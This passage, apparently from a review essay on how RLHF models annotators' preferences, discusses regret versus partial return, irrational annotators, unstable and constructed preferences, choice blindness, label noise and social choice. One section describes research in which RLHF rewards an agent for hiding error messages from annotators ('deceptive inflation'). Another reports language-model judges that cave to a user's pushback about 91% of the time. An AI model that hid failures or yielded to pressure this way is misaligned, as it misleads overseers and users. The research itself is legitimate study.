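The segment with the coin has a partial return 1 point higher, so the partial return model predicts that people choose it 73% of the time. The other segment has a regret 3 points lower, so the regret model predicts that people choose that one 95% of the time. Knox and colleagues give a more dramatic example, in which one car is speeding towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet, while another escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any points, so the partial return model predicts that people are more likely to choose the first.

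The models also treat luck differently. If a van takes a foolish gamble and wins, partial return counts the winnings, while regret counts the decision to gamble. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on how they are asked. A third model, change in expected return, compares prospects at the end of a segment with those at the start, so it also counts luck. It gives the same answers as regret when each action has only one possible result.

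The regret model requires more of the annotator, who has to recognise good decisions. Knox and colleagues accept that she will do this less reliably where she has little expertise. Seeing that a van is driving away from its goal is much easier than telling whether a chess move gives up a winning position.

### What each model lets a developer recover

A preference model can also fail by leaving out information. Adding a constant to every reward for one prompt is harmless when each reply is a complete episode, but it matters when tasks can end early. Suppose a van loses 1 point per move until it reaches its goal, so the best plan is to hurry. If it gains 1 point per move instead, the best plan is to drive around forever. For segments of equal length, the partial return model predicts the same choices in both cases, because the change adds the same amount to each segment's total. The developer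 therefore couldn't work out which task she has from any number of such comparisons. The regret model predicts different choices in the two cases, because the change alters which moves are mistakes.

Knox and colleagues give another example, in which a safe action is worth 0 and a gamble loses 10 half the time. The gamble is worth taking if it wins 11 the other half of the time, but not if it wins 9. Someone who always prefers the higher partial return will rank winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so her preferences don't distinguish them. If she sometimes made mistakes, how often she made them would indicate the size of the gaps, but this helps little at these stakes. With λ = 1, she would pick safety over the win about once in 8,000 comparisons if the prize were 9 and once in 60,000 if it were 11.

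If people choose by regret, a developer with unlimited comparisons of every possible pair of segments can provably always recover a reward function with the same best policies as the true one.

If people choose by regret, it is puzzling that methods built on partial return have worked at all. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024) explain in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* that a developer who fits a partial return model to regret-based choices recovers the optimal advantage, which is regret with its sign reversed, rather than the reward. For the van, moves towards the goal score 0, the first move away scores −2 and the move that collects the coin scores −1. These numbers aren't the points in the game, but an agent that treats them as rewards still heads for the goal. Mistaking the optimal advantage for reward therefore does little damage if the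 estimate is exact.

Estimates from finite data contain errors, and if an error gives a circular route a positive total, an agent can collect more by repeating it forever than by finishing the task. Knox and colleagues tested this on small grid worlds with simulated preferences. They found that performance got worse, but not catastrophically, as long as the data included segments in which the task ended early. These experiments assume that people choose by regret and don't test whether they do.

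### How well people fit the models

In 2022, Knox and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The workers learned the points in a delivery game much like the van example, with roadblocks, brick roads that lost more points than ordinary ones, and a sheep that ended the game at −50. Then they compared pairs of segments. Regret predicted their choices better than partial return did, and reward functions fitted using regret led to better driving. The researchers could check the learned reward against the points they had taught the workers.

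In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to make people fit the model instead of changing the model. They ran several experiments, each with a control group and two other groups, one steered towards partial return and the other towards regret.

In the first experiment, the screen showed some people each path's score and others its "opportunity cost", or regret. Nobody told them to use the numbers. In the second, people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised on example pairs and received feedback on whether they had chosen "correctly". In a follow-up, people took the same lessons and then moved to a different game with a spaceship and new point values. The last experiment in the table changed only the question. The control group read "Which path do you prefer?", and everyone else read either "Which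 path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table gives the share of choices that matched the option each model ranked highest, first in the control group and then in the group steered towards that model.

| What changed | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers on the screen | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
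| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Wording of the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

In every control group, regret fitted people's choices better than partial return did, which supports the 2022 result. But it still failed to predict between a quarter and almost half of those choices.

Showing people the numbers had a clear effect, as did training them in the same game. Training for regret did not carry over to the spaceship game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to fatigue, and the participants' reports fit that explanation. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to stay focused, the regret group averaged 2.4 and the partial return group 1.2. The regret group also rated itself worse at the calculation. It had less room for improvement as well, because the control group already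 chose largely in line with regret. Rewording the question shifted people towards partial return but not detectably towards regret.

In a further test with ten people per group, tunnels sent the van to random places. Neither reworded question had a significant effect on fit to its intended model. The question meant to encourage judging by expected outcomes ("Which path do you prefer to start with?") pushed people towards judging by regret instead, so the effect of a question's wording is evidently hard to predict.

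A closer fit between people's choices and the model usually led to better learned rewards. One exception was partial return in the original game. Training people to use it made their choices fit closely, but the reward functions learned from those choices performed poorly, probably because choices based on partial return can't determine the constant. The results improved when the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one path reached the goal early.

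The samples are small, and the significance tests count hundreds of choices that came from only nine or ten people per group. The researchers also excluded 19 of 49 participants in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the wording experiment. Some had failed a comprehension test. Others had preferred a path that ended at the sheep to one that didn't, which is a blunder under both models. Excluding these people makes both models look better than they would with unfiltered annotators.

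### Why the difference mostly disappears for single replies

For a chatbot's reply to a single prompt, the whole reply usually counts as one action. Both replies start from the same prompt, so *V\** is the same for each and cancels when one regret is subtracted from the other. If the episode ends with the reply, no future reward remains, and *Q\** is just the reward for that reply:

$$\text{regret}(B)-\text{regret}(A)=Q^*(x,A)-Q^*(x,B)=r(x,A)-r(x,B)$$

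The two models then make identical predictions, and the debate about vans has no bearing on which reply scores higher.

Real conversations often continue after a reply, so an annotator's score for the reply may include the value she expects from the rest of the conversation. Suppose a customer asks for a poem about a goldfish and one reply is "Is it for a child or a magazine?" That reply contains no poem, but the annotator may still prefer it because she expects a better poem to follow.

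Standard training treats that score as an immediate reward and gives later turns zero weight. Knox and colleagues argue in their 2024 paper that the zero weight is arbitrary if the score is a reward, but makes sense if it is an optimal advantage, because an advantage already takes the future into account. The policy would learn to ask the question under either interpretation. The difference would matter more if developers trained on comparisons of whole conversations. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think such training isn't yet common and expect their methods to be most useful for it.

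### Repairing the measurement or replacing it

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change only how a person uses their underlying reward function to answer, not the reward function itself. The question "Which path do you prefer?" is ambiguous because annotators might judge the path alone or also count what happens next. If the methods do work as described, telling annotators which is meant removes a source of measurement error without changing what they want.

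The reworded questions fit this description fairly well, but the training experiment fits it less well because the trained groups also answered a different final question. People trained for partial return had to say which path had "the highest score so far". Anyone who knows the points can work that out, whether or not they care about the score or think it's a good way to compare paths. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, this group averaged 4.2 out of 7, where 7 meant "always". The group trained for regret averaged 6.3 for its own rule. Both groups matched their assigned model about 75% of the time, so a developer looking only at the fit would not have seen that the partial return group agreed with its rule much less often.

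Replacing the question does no harm in the experiments, because the researchers wanted to recover points they had taught. An annotator comparing poems has no such points. Training her to apply a formula would also mean supplying the standard, and her answers would then measure how well she applies it, not what she prefers. Such answers can still be worth collecting, and developers already do something similar when they give annotators detailed guidelines.

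Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have a strong practical argument for steering people. Even a perfect description of how people choose might be too complicated to learn from, and a developer might learn more from answers to a simpler question. They also suggest asking people to judge both outcomes and decisions. Asking about outcomes shows that winning a lottery is better than losing it, while asking about decisions shows that buying the ticket was a mistake, so the two together give more information than either alone. This seems the most promising use of their method, because each answer stays labelled with the question the annotator was asked.

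### Separating wants from errors

The same behaviour can result from different combinations of what a person wants and how well they choose. If a driver steers his van away from its goal to collect a coin, he might love coins and have planned the trip well, he might want to reach the goal but be short-sighted, or he might even hate coins and choose badly every time.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann turned this observation into a general result in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They describe a person as a reward function together with a planner, the process that turns the reward into behaviour, mistakes included. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so even a complete record of what someone would do in every situation fits every possible reward function.

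They mostly argue that the natural response, choosing the simplest explanation, fails. A few extra lines turn a short description of the person's behaviour into a planner that ignores rewards and produces that behaviour, paired with a reward of zero for everything. A few other lines turn it into a perfect planner, paired with a reward for doing exactly what the person does. Reversing the signs in that pair gives a person who wants the opposite of everything they do and always fails to get it. All three explanations are absurd, yet each is almost as simple as any explanation could be. The sensible explanation also has to specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, so it is probably more complicated.

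The Boltzmann formula contains a small version of the problem. Its predictions depend only on λ multiplied by the reward, so reversing the sign of both leaves the predictions unchanged. A person with λ = 1 who likes loose verse makes the same choices as a person with λ = −1 who hates it. Developers rule out the second person by assuming that λ is positive, meaning that people pick what is better for them more often than what is worse. The comparisons can't confirm this assumption, but almost everyone would accept it.

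This is roughly the reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, who largely agree with it. They conclude that a developer needs some assumptions about what counts as a mistake that don't come from the behaviour itself. The dispute is over how much the developer has to assume. Rohin Shah and colleagues showed in 2019 that an algorithm can learn something about a simulated person's biases if it is given the true reward in some tasks, or if it starts by assuming that the person is close to rational. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality: both bad and good for reward inference*, found that a simulated person with a known bias can reveal more about the reward than a perfectly rational one. They also found that treating a systematic bias as random noise, as the Boltzmann model does, could be worse than learning nothing from the person.

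Even a small mistake in the assumed model of people can cause a large error in the inferred reward. *On the sensitivity of reward inference to misspecified human models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2023) constructs tiny biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but it also identifies reasonable conditions under which the error grows only in proportion to the mistake. Reward learning can therefore still be useful despite the impossibility result, but that result does mean that a claim such as "annotators value long answers" always depends on an assumption that they aren't mistaking length for quality, and more comparisons of the same kind won't test that assumption.

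### Annotators who see only part of what happened

Some errors have nothing to do with the annotator's reasoning. A software agent may run dozens of commands and show her only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model an annotator who is Boltzmann-rational about what she believes happened. If *o* is what she saw of each attempt, then

$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\lambda\,(\mathbb{E}[r\mid o_A]-\mathbb{E}[r\mid o_B])\big)$$

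Suppose a successful installation is worth 5 and a failed one 0. An annotator who sees an error message knows the installation failed. If she sees a log with no messages, she thinks success is 80% likely and values the attempt at 4. When she compares two failed attempts, one with its error messages visible and one with them hidden, the model with λ = 1 gives her a 98% chance of preferring the second, although both are worth 0. A reward model fitted to her choices would reward hiding errors. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation.

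They also describe a less obvious failure, overjustification, in which the agent sacrifices reward to look good. Suppose a silent, successful installation is worth 5, and printing a detailed log proves that the installation worked but wastes time worth 0.5. The annotator values the detailed attempt at 4.5 and the silent one at only 4, so she prefers the detailed one 62% of the time. The log might be worth the time to a user who needs reassurance, but the reward function in this example gives reassurance no value.

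Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF produces one or both of these behaviours under certain conditions. The annotator has made no logical error, and raising λ would only make her choose the worse attempt more reliably. If the developer knows what she could see and what she would infer from it, her choices sometimes determine the true reward up to a constant. In other cases, several reward functions still fit her choices however much data she provides, because what she sees doesn't distinguish the outcomes that matter.

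### Varying the consistency parameter

Most RLHF systems use one λ for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose lowering it for choices that look biased. A language model reads the prompt, both answers and the annotator's choice, and estimates the probability *D* that a cognitive bias influenced the choice. The consistency parameter for that comparison becomes

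$$\lambda=\sigma\big(k(\theta-D)\big)$$

where θ sets how much suspicion the system tolerates and *k* sets how sharply λ falls beyond that point. A choice that appears unbiased gets a λ near 1, and a very suspicious one gets a λ near 0.

Suppose that three annotators choose a biased answer and one chooses the correct answer. With λ = 1 for all four choices, the best fit scores the biased answer 1.1 higher. If the three suspicious choices get λ = 0.1 instead, the correct answer scores about 1.6 higher. Lowering λ equally for all four choices would only widen the biased answer's lead.

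Horter and colleagues tested the method on questions designed to trigger known biases. One is the Linda problem, in which people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and often judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The researchers used simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. On the larger of two datasets, with 2,900 test questions, the language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training on these choices. Accuracy fell to about 1.8% after training with λ fixed at 1, but rose to 67.6% after training with the variable λ. Scores on a separate test of truthfulness barely changed.

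The improvement depended on whether the judging model could recognise each bias. For the 21 biases it detected with more than 85% accuracy, correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points compared with ordinary training. For the four it detected less than 55% of the time, they rose by at most one point. On this dataset, the researchers also used 20 labelled examples of each bias to check whether the judge had its direction backwards, and reversed its scores where it did. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that someone has to supply information like this, because the choices alone can't show which direction is the mistake.

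Lowering λ also treats bias as a reason to ignore a choice. This is cautious, but it discards whatever the biased choice could have revealed. Chan and colleagues instead modelled a person's irrationality directly, which let them use the bias as evidence.

Horter and colleagues recognise a risk of paternalism in letting a language model overrule what people said, but say they intervene only where decades of psychology have shown that people choose less rationally. This defence is convincing for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer, but less convincing for an annotator who prefers a soothing reply about a medical symptom to a frank one. A judging model might flag her choice as bias when she simply values comfort, and no probability theorem can show which it is. The method also assumes that she holds a true preference, which she would have expressed without the bias.

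## Whether annotators have a preference to report

An annotator may not already attach a reward to each output when she is asked to choose between them. The models of choice described so far assume that she does, even if her answer reflects those rewards badly. But someone who has to pick one of two goldfish poems will pick one even if she has no view of them.

For about sixty years, survey researchers and psychologists have studied whether people hold the preferences they report, mostly with political opinions and gambles. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) apply that research to RLHF. They accept that annotators often have preferences, especially when one output is clearly better, but argue that developers should find out which answers express a preference before working on better ways to combine the answers.

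### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that when people answered the same political questions at different times, their answers on several issues were barely correlated. Many of them apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. People give non-attitudes to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding a "don't know" option can change a survey's results dramatically. Unstable answers alone don't prove that people lack an opinion, since a vague question could also cause them. But non-attitudes also fail to predict what people do and don't fit with their other opinions, according to Ghafouri and colleagues' summary of the research.

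Non-attitudes do surprisingly little harm in a comparison if the annotators who have them answer at random. Suppose 40% of annotators always prefer poem A to poem B, and the other 60% have no view and toss a coin. A wins 70% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry model scores A 0.85 higher than B. The developer gets the order right, though she will think that everyone mildly prefers A when a minority firmly prefers it and the rest have no view.

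Problems arise when people without a preference follow a habit instead of choosing at random. If B is longer and the 60% without a preference pick the longer poem nine times out of ten, B wins 54% of the comparisons. The reward model then scores B higher, although everyone with a preference prefers A.

### Preferences put together while answering

People often have relevant wants but haven't combined them into a ranking. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that they then build a preference as they answer, called a constructed preference, from whichever considerations seem relevant at that moment. One sign of this is that people respond differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", even though both describe the same fact.

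The classic experiment, reported in Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), used pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The 173 students, all men, first said which bet in each pair they would rather play. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning each, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it.

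Anyone who values the safe bet more should choose it and also ask a higher price for it. The table gives the share of all answers in each combination of choice and price.

| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

After choosing the safe bet, students asked a higher price for the long shot 83% of the time. Of the 173 students, 127 did so every time they chose the safe bet.

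Indifference can't explain the result. Students also rated how strongly they preferred the bet they chose, and the ratings were just as high among those who reversed as among those who didn't. Random mistakes can't explain it either. Lichtenstein and Slovic tried a model in which students truly favour the safe bet with probability *p*, whichever question they answer, and sometimes slip when choosing or pricing. To fit the results, *p*(1 − *p*) would have to equal 0.295, but it can't exceed 0.25 for any probability.

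Their own explanation is that people attend to different things when answering the two questions. A person setting a price starts from the amount to win and adjusts it downwards, usually not far enough, so the $16 largely determines the price. Someone choosing between two bets has no such starting point. Reversals were less common when another group of students named the most they would pay for a bet, instead of the least they would sell it for, though these students also saw different bets.

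A further experiment tested whether carelessness explained the reversals. Fourteen students played for real money on a roulette wheel. They went through the choices and the prices three times each, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the last round, and only the last round counted. Eleven still reversed at least once. The experimenter then pointed out the inconsistency and pressed them to change their answers. Six did so fairly readily. Three gave in only after he showed them a series of trades by which he could keep taking their points, and two insisted that both answers reflected their true feelings. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, also found the reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

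These people had something to report each time, and their answers were far from random. But they had no single ranking behind both answers, and a latent reward is supposed to be such a ranking.

Ghafouri and colleagues describe the reversals as conflicts between choosing and rating on a numerical scale, the two formats that developers use. But the 1971 experiments compared people's choices between bets with the prices they put on them, and earlier work by Lichtenstein and Slovic had found that ratings of a bet's attractiveness depended mainly on the probabilities, as choices did. So the experiments don't show that ratings and comparisons of chatbot replies will conflict, though they do show that the form of a question can determine which features people weigh, and that someone who always asks in the same form won't notice.

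### One word, several questions

A developer may also misread stable answers. Suppose annotators judge which of two replies about a worrying symptom is more helpful. One takes "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and a third clear about what to do next. They may agree about what a frightened patient needs and still pick different replies, because they interpret "helpful" differently.

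Researchers who design psychological tests call the missing property measurement invariance. A question has it if it measures the same thing in every group that answers it. Without it, averages across groups are misleading. Annotators' choices alone don't show whether they disagree about values or about what the word means. A disagreement about values might justify training different models for different people, but a disagreement about meaning calls for a clearer question.

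Ghafouri and colleagues recommend replacing broad terms with specific ones, such as accuracy or completeness, and interviewing some annotators about how they understood the task. Detailed guidelines can serve the same purpose.

### Rating the same thing twice

Ghafouri and colleagues examined two public datasets to see how stable annotators' answers are. One comes from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to 21 language models about subjects of their own choosing. Participants rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing them the number. They received no guidelines on what made a reply good. The other comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness from 0 to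 100.

PRISM already contained a hint that people don't simply apply views they held beforehand when they judge replies. Before the conversations, participants said how important they found qualities such as factuality and creativity. Afterwards, they said which qualities had made them pick a reply, and these answers correlated only weakly with the earlier ones. Kirk and colleagues caution that the conversations, the models or the task design may explain the weak correlation.

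Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of items that were similar in meaning and rated by the same person. They called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. By this standard, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms.

The PRISM rates are hard to interpret. A median of 56% is odd given an overall rate of 20%, and one robustness check includes 43,933 PRISM pairs at the same similarity threshold, 55% of them inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues mention a wider pool of pairs but don't explain how it relates to the 683.

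Similar items also aren't identical. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had the same prompt and the same reply, so in the other 71 the annotator may have had a reason to change her score. The prompts in PluriHarms differ by design, since Li and colleagues had a language model write eleven versions of each request, from harmless to clearly harmful, and then selected from these.

All 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three pairs to be equivalent and four to differ in a way that should affect the rating. On the equivalent pairs, the two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 47 of 281 observations (17%). On the others, annotators rated the milder prompt more than 15 points above the worse one in 31 of 392 observations (8%). The combined rate, 78 of 673 (12%), is a better estimate of serious inconsistency than 36%.

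In the most striking case, one annotator gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests, in different technical language, for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems. Ghafouri and colleagues read this as a constructed preference, driven by wording. But annotators on average also rated one version 15 points higher, and the request is hard to understand without some knowledge of reactors. Someone firmly against sabotaging a power station could fail to recognise a plan for doing it, so her rating could contain a factual mistake even if her values were entirely settled. When the prompts were two harmless questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% of annotators rated them more than 30 points apart.

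### The 44 exact repeats

In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the annotator, prompt, reply and model were all the same, but the scores differed by 15 to 90 points. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted these cases by likely cause.

| Classification | Cases | Example, with one person's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A friendly reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral reply on whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 |
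| Measurement artifact, such as careless reading | 4 | A reply that merely repeated the prompt: 47 and 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 |

The percentages in this classification apply only to people who had contradicted themselves, because the researchers selected the 44 cases for inconsistency. The 25 non-attitudes are 57% of those cases, and the researchers say the sample can't show what share of all ratings are non-attitudes.

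The labels are also interpretations. The researchers classified cases as non-attitudes by asking whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about that kind of content. They thought no one could for greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes. The other seven non-attitudes concerned factual questions, and none involved opinions, values or creative tasks, which made up 18 of the cases. Ghafouri and colleagues worry most about value judgements, but their clearest examples of absent preferences are greetings and thanks.

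PRISM's design also allows a more mundane explanation. After the opening turn of a conversation, participants rated two replies from the same model side by side, and for a prompt like "thank you" the two could easily be identical. The filters that produced the 44 cases didn't require the ratings to come from different screens, so both ratings in a case could come from one such pair. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale, so the participant may have rated one copy and left the other slider alone. This is only a guess, but it would be easy to check.

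### Removing inconsistent annotators

Ghafouri and colleagues' most quoted result is that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. It rests on a different measure of inconsistency. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and calculated for each person and theme

$$\text{inconsistency}=\frac{\text{variance of her ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance of equally many of her ratings drawn at random}}$$

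An annotator counts as consistent if her ratio is well below 1, but no annotator rates the same item twice. Two annotators could have ratings that are equally spread out overall but treat questions about self-harm differently. One gives mild questions a 20 and dangerous ones an 80, while the other gives them all a 90. The first gets the higher ratio and counts as less consistent, although she may have read more carefully.

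On average, annotators with low ratios rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful than annotators with high ratios did. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency is biased towards leniency and isn't just noise. The measure itself could produce some of this pattern, since a person who considers a whole topic dangerous will give its prompts similarly high ratings.

The researchers then simulated panels of five annotators, with a majority needed to call a prompt harmful. Panels drawn only from the more consistent half reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 of the 150 prompts. Panels drawn only from the less consistent half differed on 11. The published 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two, 28 out of 150, but removing the less consistent half changes only the 17 verdicts, or 11%. The 13.2 points are also the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would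 move the overall average by only about half as much.

Even 11% would matter for a safety filter. But removing these annotators may not improve the labels, because some of them may sincerely see less harm. Ghafouri and colleagues didn't test whether filtering improves a reward model, which they call an open question.

### Choice blindness

If annotators hold definite preferences, we might expect them to notice when someone attributes the opposite choice to them. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the one they had picked for the other. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave detailed reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. The researchers called this choice blindness.

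*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) repeated the trick with an RLHF task. Fifty online workers each compared 20 pairs of AI replies from a public Anthropic dataset. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the reply they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as their selection, and asked them to explain why they had chosen it. The reply they had actually chosen was no longer visible. Participants did not object to 182 (91%) of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 never objected.

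One participant chose a reply explaining how Lucifer became associated with the planet Venus. When shown the rejected reply, which said that Lucifer was a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

The written explanations are more mixed than the 91% suggests. In 42 cases, people defended the swapped reply by pointing to its content. In 69, their reasons matched the reply they had originally picked, even though they were looking at the other one. Another 71 explanations were too vague to match either reply, and the remaining 18 reported the swap. Nine participants who never objected during the task described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Some people evidently remembered their choice or suspected a swap but didn't say so during the task.

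An annotator who fails to notice a swap may still have had a preference. She can read two unfamiliar paragraphs, sincerely prefer one, and lose track of which was which a moment later. The swap also came after she had chosen. In ordinary RLHF, the developer would already have recorded her real choice, and nothing she saw afterward could change that record. Wu would have had to show people the same pair again to test whether the choice was stable, and he lists that test as future work.

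The experiment does undermine a common way of checking choices. Developers sometimes ask annotators to explain their choices, and a fluent explanation seems to confirm that the choice reflects a considered preference. But in at least 42 of 200 cases, people fluently explained their choice of a reply they had just rejected. The study is a small preprint by one author, who used language models to code the explanations, and its participants were crowdworkers with no special training. Still, its main result is close to what Johansson and colleagues found with faces.

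AI judges now make many of these comparisons, so Wu gave fifteen language models a version of the same test. Nine almost always objected when told that they had chosen the reply they had rejected. But when a user said that the rejected reply was better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model gave in 91% of the time. So we can't assume that AI judgements are stable either, although an AI judge in a training pipeline doesn't normally face a user who argues with it.

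### How wrong labels affect a reward model

Wu also tested what unreliable choices would do to training. He took about 160,000 comparisons from the same dataset, reversed a random share of them and trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters. He measured how often the model scored the chosen reply higher (accuracy) and the average gap between the two scores (margin).

For the smaller model, reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% lowered it by 4.5. The margin shrank much faster, halving when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and 33% for the larger one. A developer who watches only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal.

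Much of this follows from the Bradley–Terry formula. If A truly beats B with probability *p* and a random share *q* of the labels are reversed, the observed win rate is

$$p' = q + (1-2q)\,p$$

With a true gap of 1, A wins 73% of the time. Reversing 30% of the labels lowers the observed win rate to 59% and the fitted gap to 0.37. A still ranks higher until half the labels are reversed, which is why accuracy holds up. The fitted gap halves when about 23% of the labels are reversed, a rate between Wu's two figures.

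So the stable accuracy is partly good news. Random errors compress the scores without changing which output is better, and a developer can offset some of the compression by weakening the KL penalty. But she can't recover the lost precision, which matters most for close comparisons. When Wu reversed the 30% of pairs with the smallest margins, the signal almost disappeared, while reversing the 30% with the largest margins left it mostly intact.

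Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 replies, and judged the picks with a model trained on the original labels. With half the labels reversed, the picks were no better than random ones, but the corrupted model's own scores kept rising as the number of replies grew, so a developer looking at those scores would have seen steady improvement.

Fifty per cent is an extreme case, and neither of Wu's experiments connects it to real annotators. The 91% measures how often swaps went unnoticed, not how often labels were wrong. Random reversals are also the mildest kind of error. Constructed preferences, as Wu points out, lean in particular directions, which can change the order as well as the gaps.

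### How much the standard picture can absorb

A defender of RLHF can fairly reply that annotators can judge most of what they are asked to judge, and the data support this. Even among similar items, 80% of the 683 PRISM pairs were less than 15 points apart, as were about 70% of the observations on the equivalent PluriHarms pairs. Both analyses also concern scores for single items, whereas reward models usually learn from comparisons. Someone might rate a poem 60 one day and 85 the next because she is in a better mood, yet prefer it to the same alternative on both days. None of this work measures how often annotators would reverse a comparison.

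Weak or constructed preferences can still carry information, as Ghafouri and colleagues accept. If an annotator picks A over B in 75% of contexts, a model that scores A about 1.1 higher than B describes her fairly. But estimating that rate requires varied contexts, and a developer usually has one interface and one set of instructions. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's study, for example, students split almost evenly between safe bets and long shots when they chose, but 88% of their answers favoured the long shots when they named prices, so a developer who had collected only prices would have seen a strong and consistent preference for long shots.

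Statisticians can also build richer noise models, with a separate reliability for each annotator or an effect for each wording. Ghafouri and colleagues object that different failures need different treatment, because a non-attitude should be discarded while a constructed preference requires a better question. A good enough model could represent that distinction, but one choice per pair doesn't provide enough data to tell a random answer from a close call. Fitting such a model takes repeated and reworded questions, which standard datasets lack.

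Inattention is the hardest explanation to exclude. Ghafouri and colleagues say that inconsistencies persist among annotators who pass attention checks, but they give no separate figures for those people. A score of 47 for a reply that only repeats the prompt suggests that the annotator did not read it, and the erratic scores for "Hello" may have the same cause. The roulette experiment addresses this problem for gambles, because the students had money at stake and were reminded of their earlier answers. Neither Ghafouri and colleagues nor Wu ran a comparable experiment on chatbot replies. The remedy depends on the cause, since careless annotators need more time or better pay, while those with no opinion need a button to report that.

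Researchers could test some of this cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest showing each annotator 5 to 8% of her items a second time, at least 20 items later, and adding an "unsure" option. In their example, 500 repeated judgements add $250 to a budget of $5,000. Rewording some of the questions would show how much the answers depend on phrasing. These checks would not detect an annotator who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "comforting".

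## Many annotators, one reward

Annotators with settled preferences can still disagree with one another, but the reward model has to give every output a single score. Developers usually treat this as a statistical problem and look for the scores that best fit all the annotators' comparisons. But a procedure that turns many people's conflicting choices into one ranking is also a voting rule, even if nobody chose it as one. Researchers have therefore begun to study RLHF with social choice theory, the mathematics of combining individual preferences into a collective decision.

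### A majority that cares less

Suppose that 70% of annotators value output A 1 unit more than output B, and the other 30% value B 3 units more than A. If everyone chooses by the logistic formula with λ = 1, people in the larger group pick A 73% of the time and people in the smaller group pick it 5% of the time. Over all the comparisons, A's win rate is

$$0.7\,\sigma(1)+0.3\,\sigma(-3)\approx 0.53$$

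The fitted reward is therefore about 0.1 higher for A. Average utility favours B, because 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2.

The two differ because the logistic curve flattens. A preference three times as strong moves the probability of a choice only about twice as far from 50%. If the annotators always chose the option they preferred, A would win 70% of the comparisons, and the strength of the minority's preference would have no effect.

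Averaging utilities assumes that one person's unit of value equals another's, which not everyone would accept. Someone who thinks each person should have one vote will see nothing wrong with A's win. But one vote per person is a view about fairness, and a developer who fits the usual loss adopts something close to it without having considered it.

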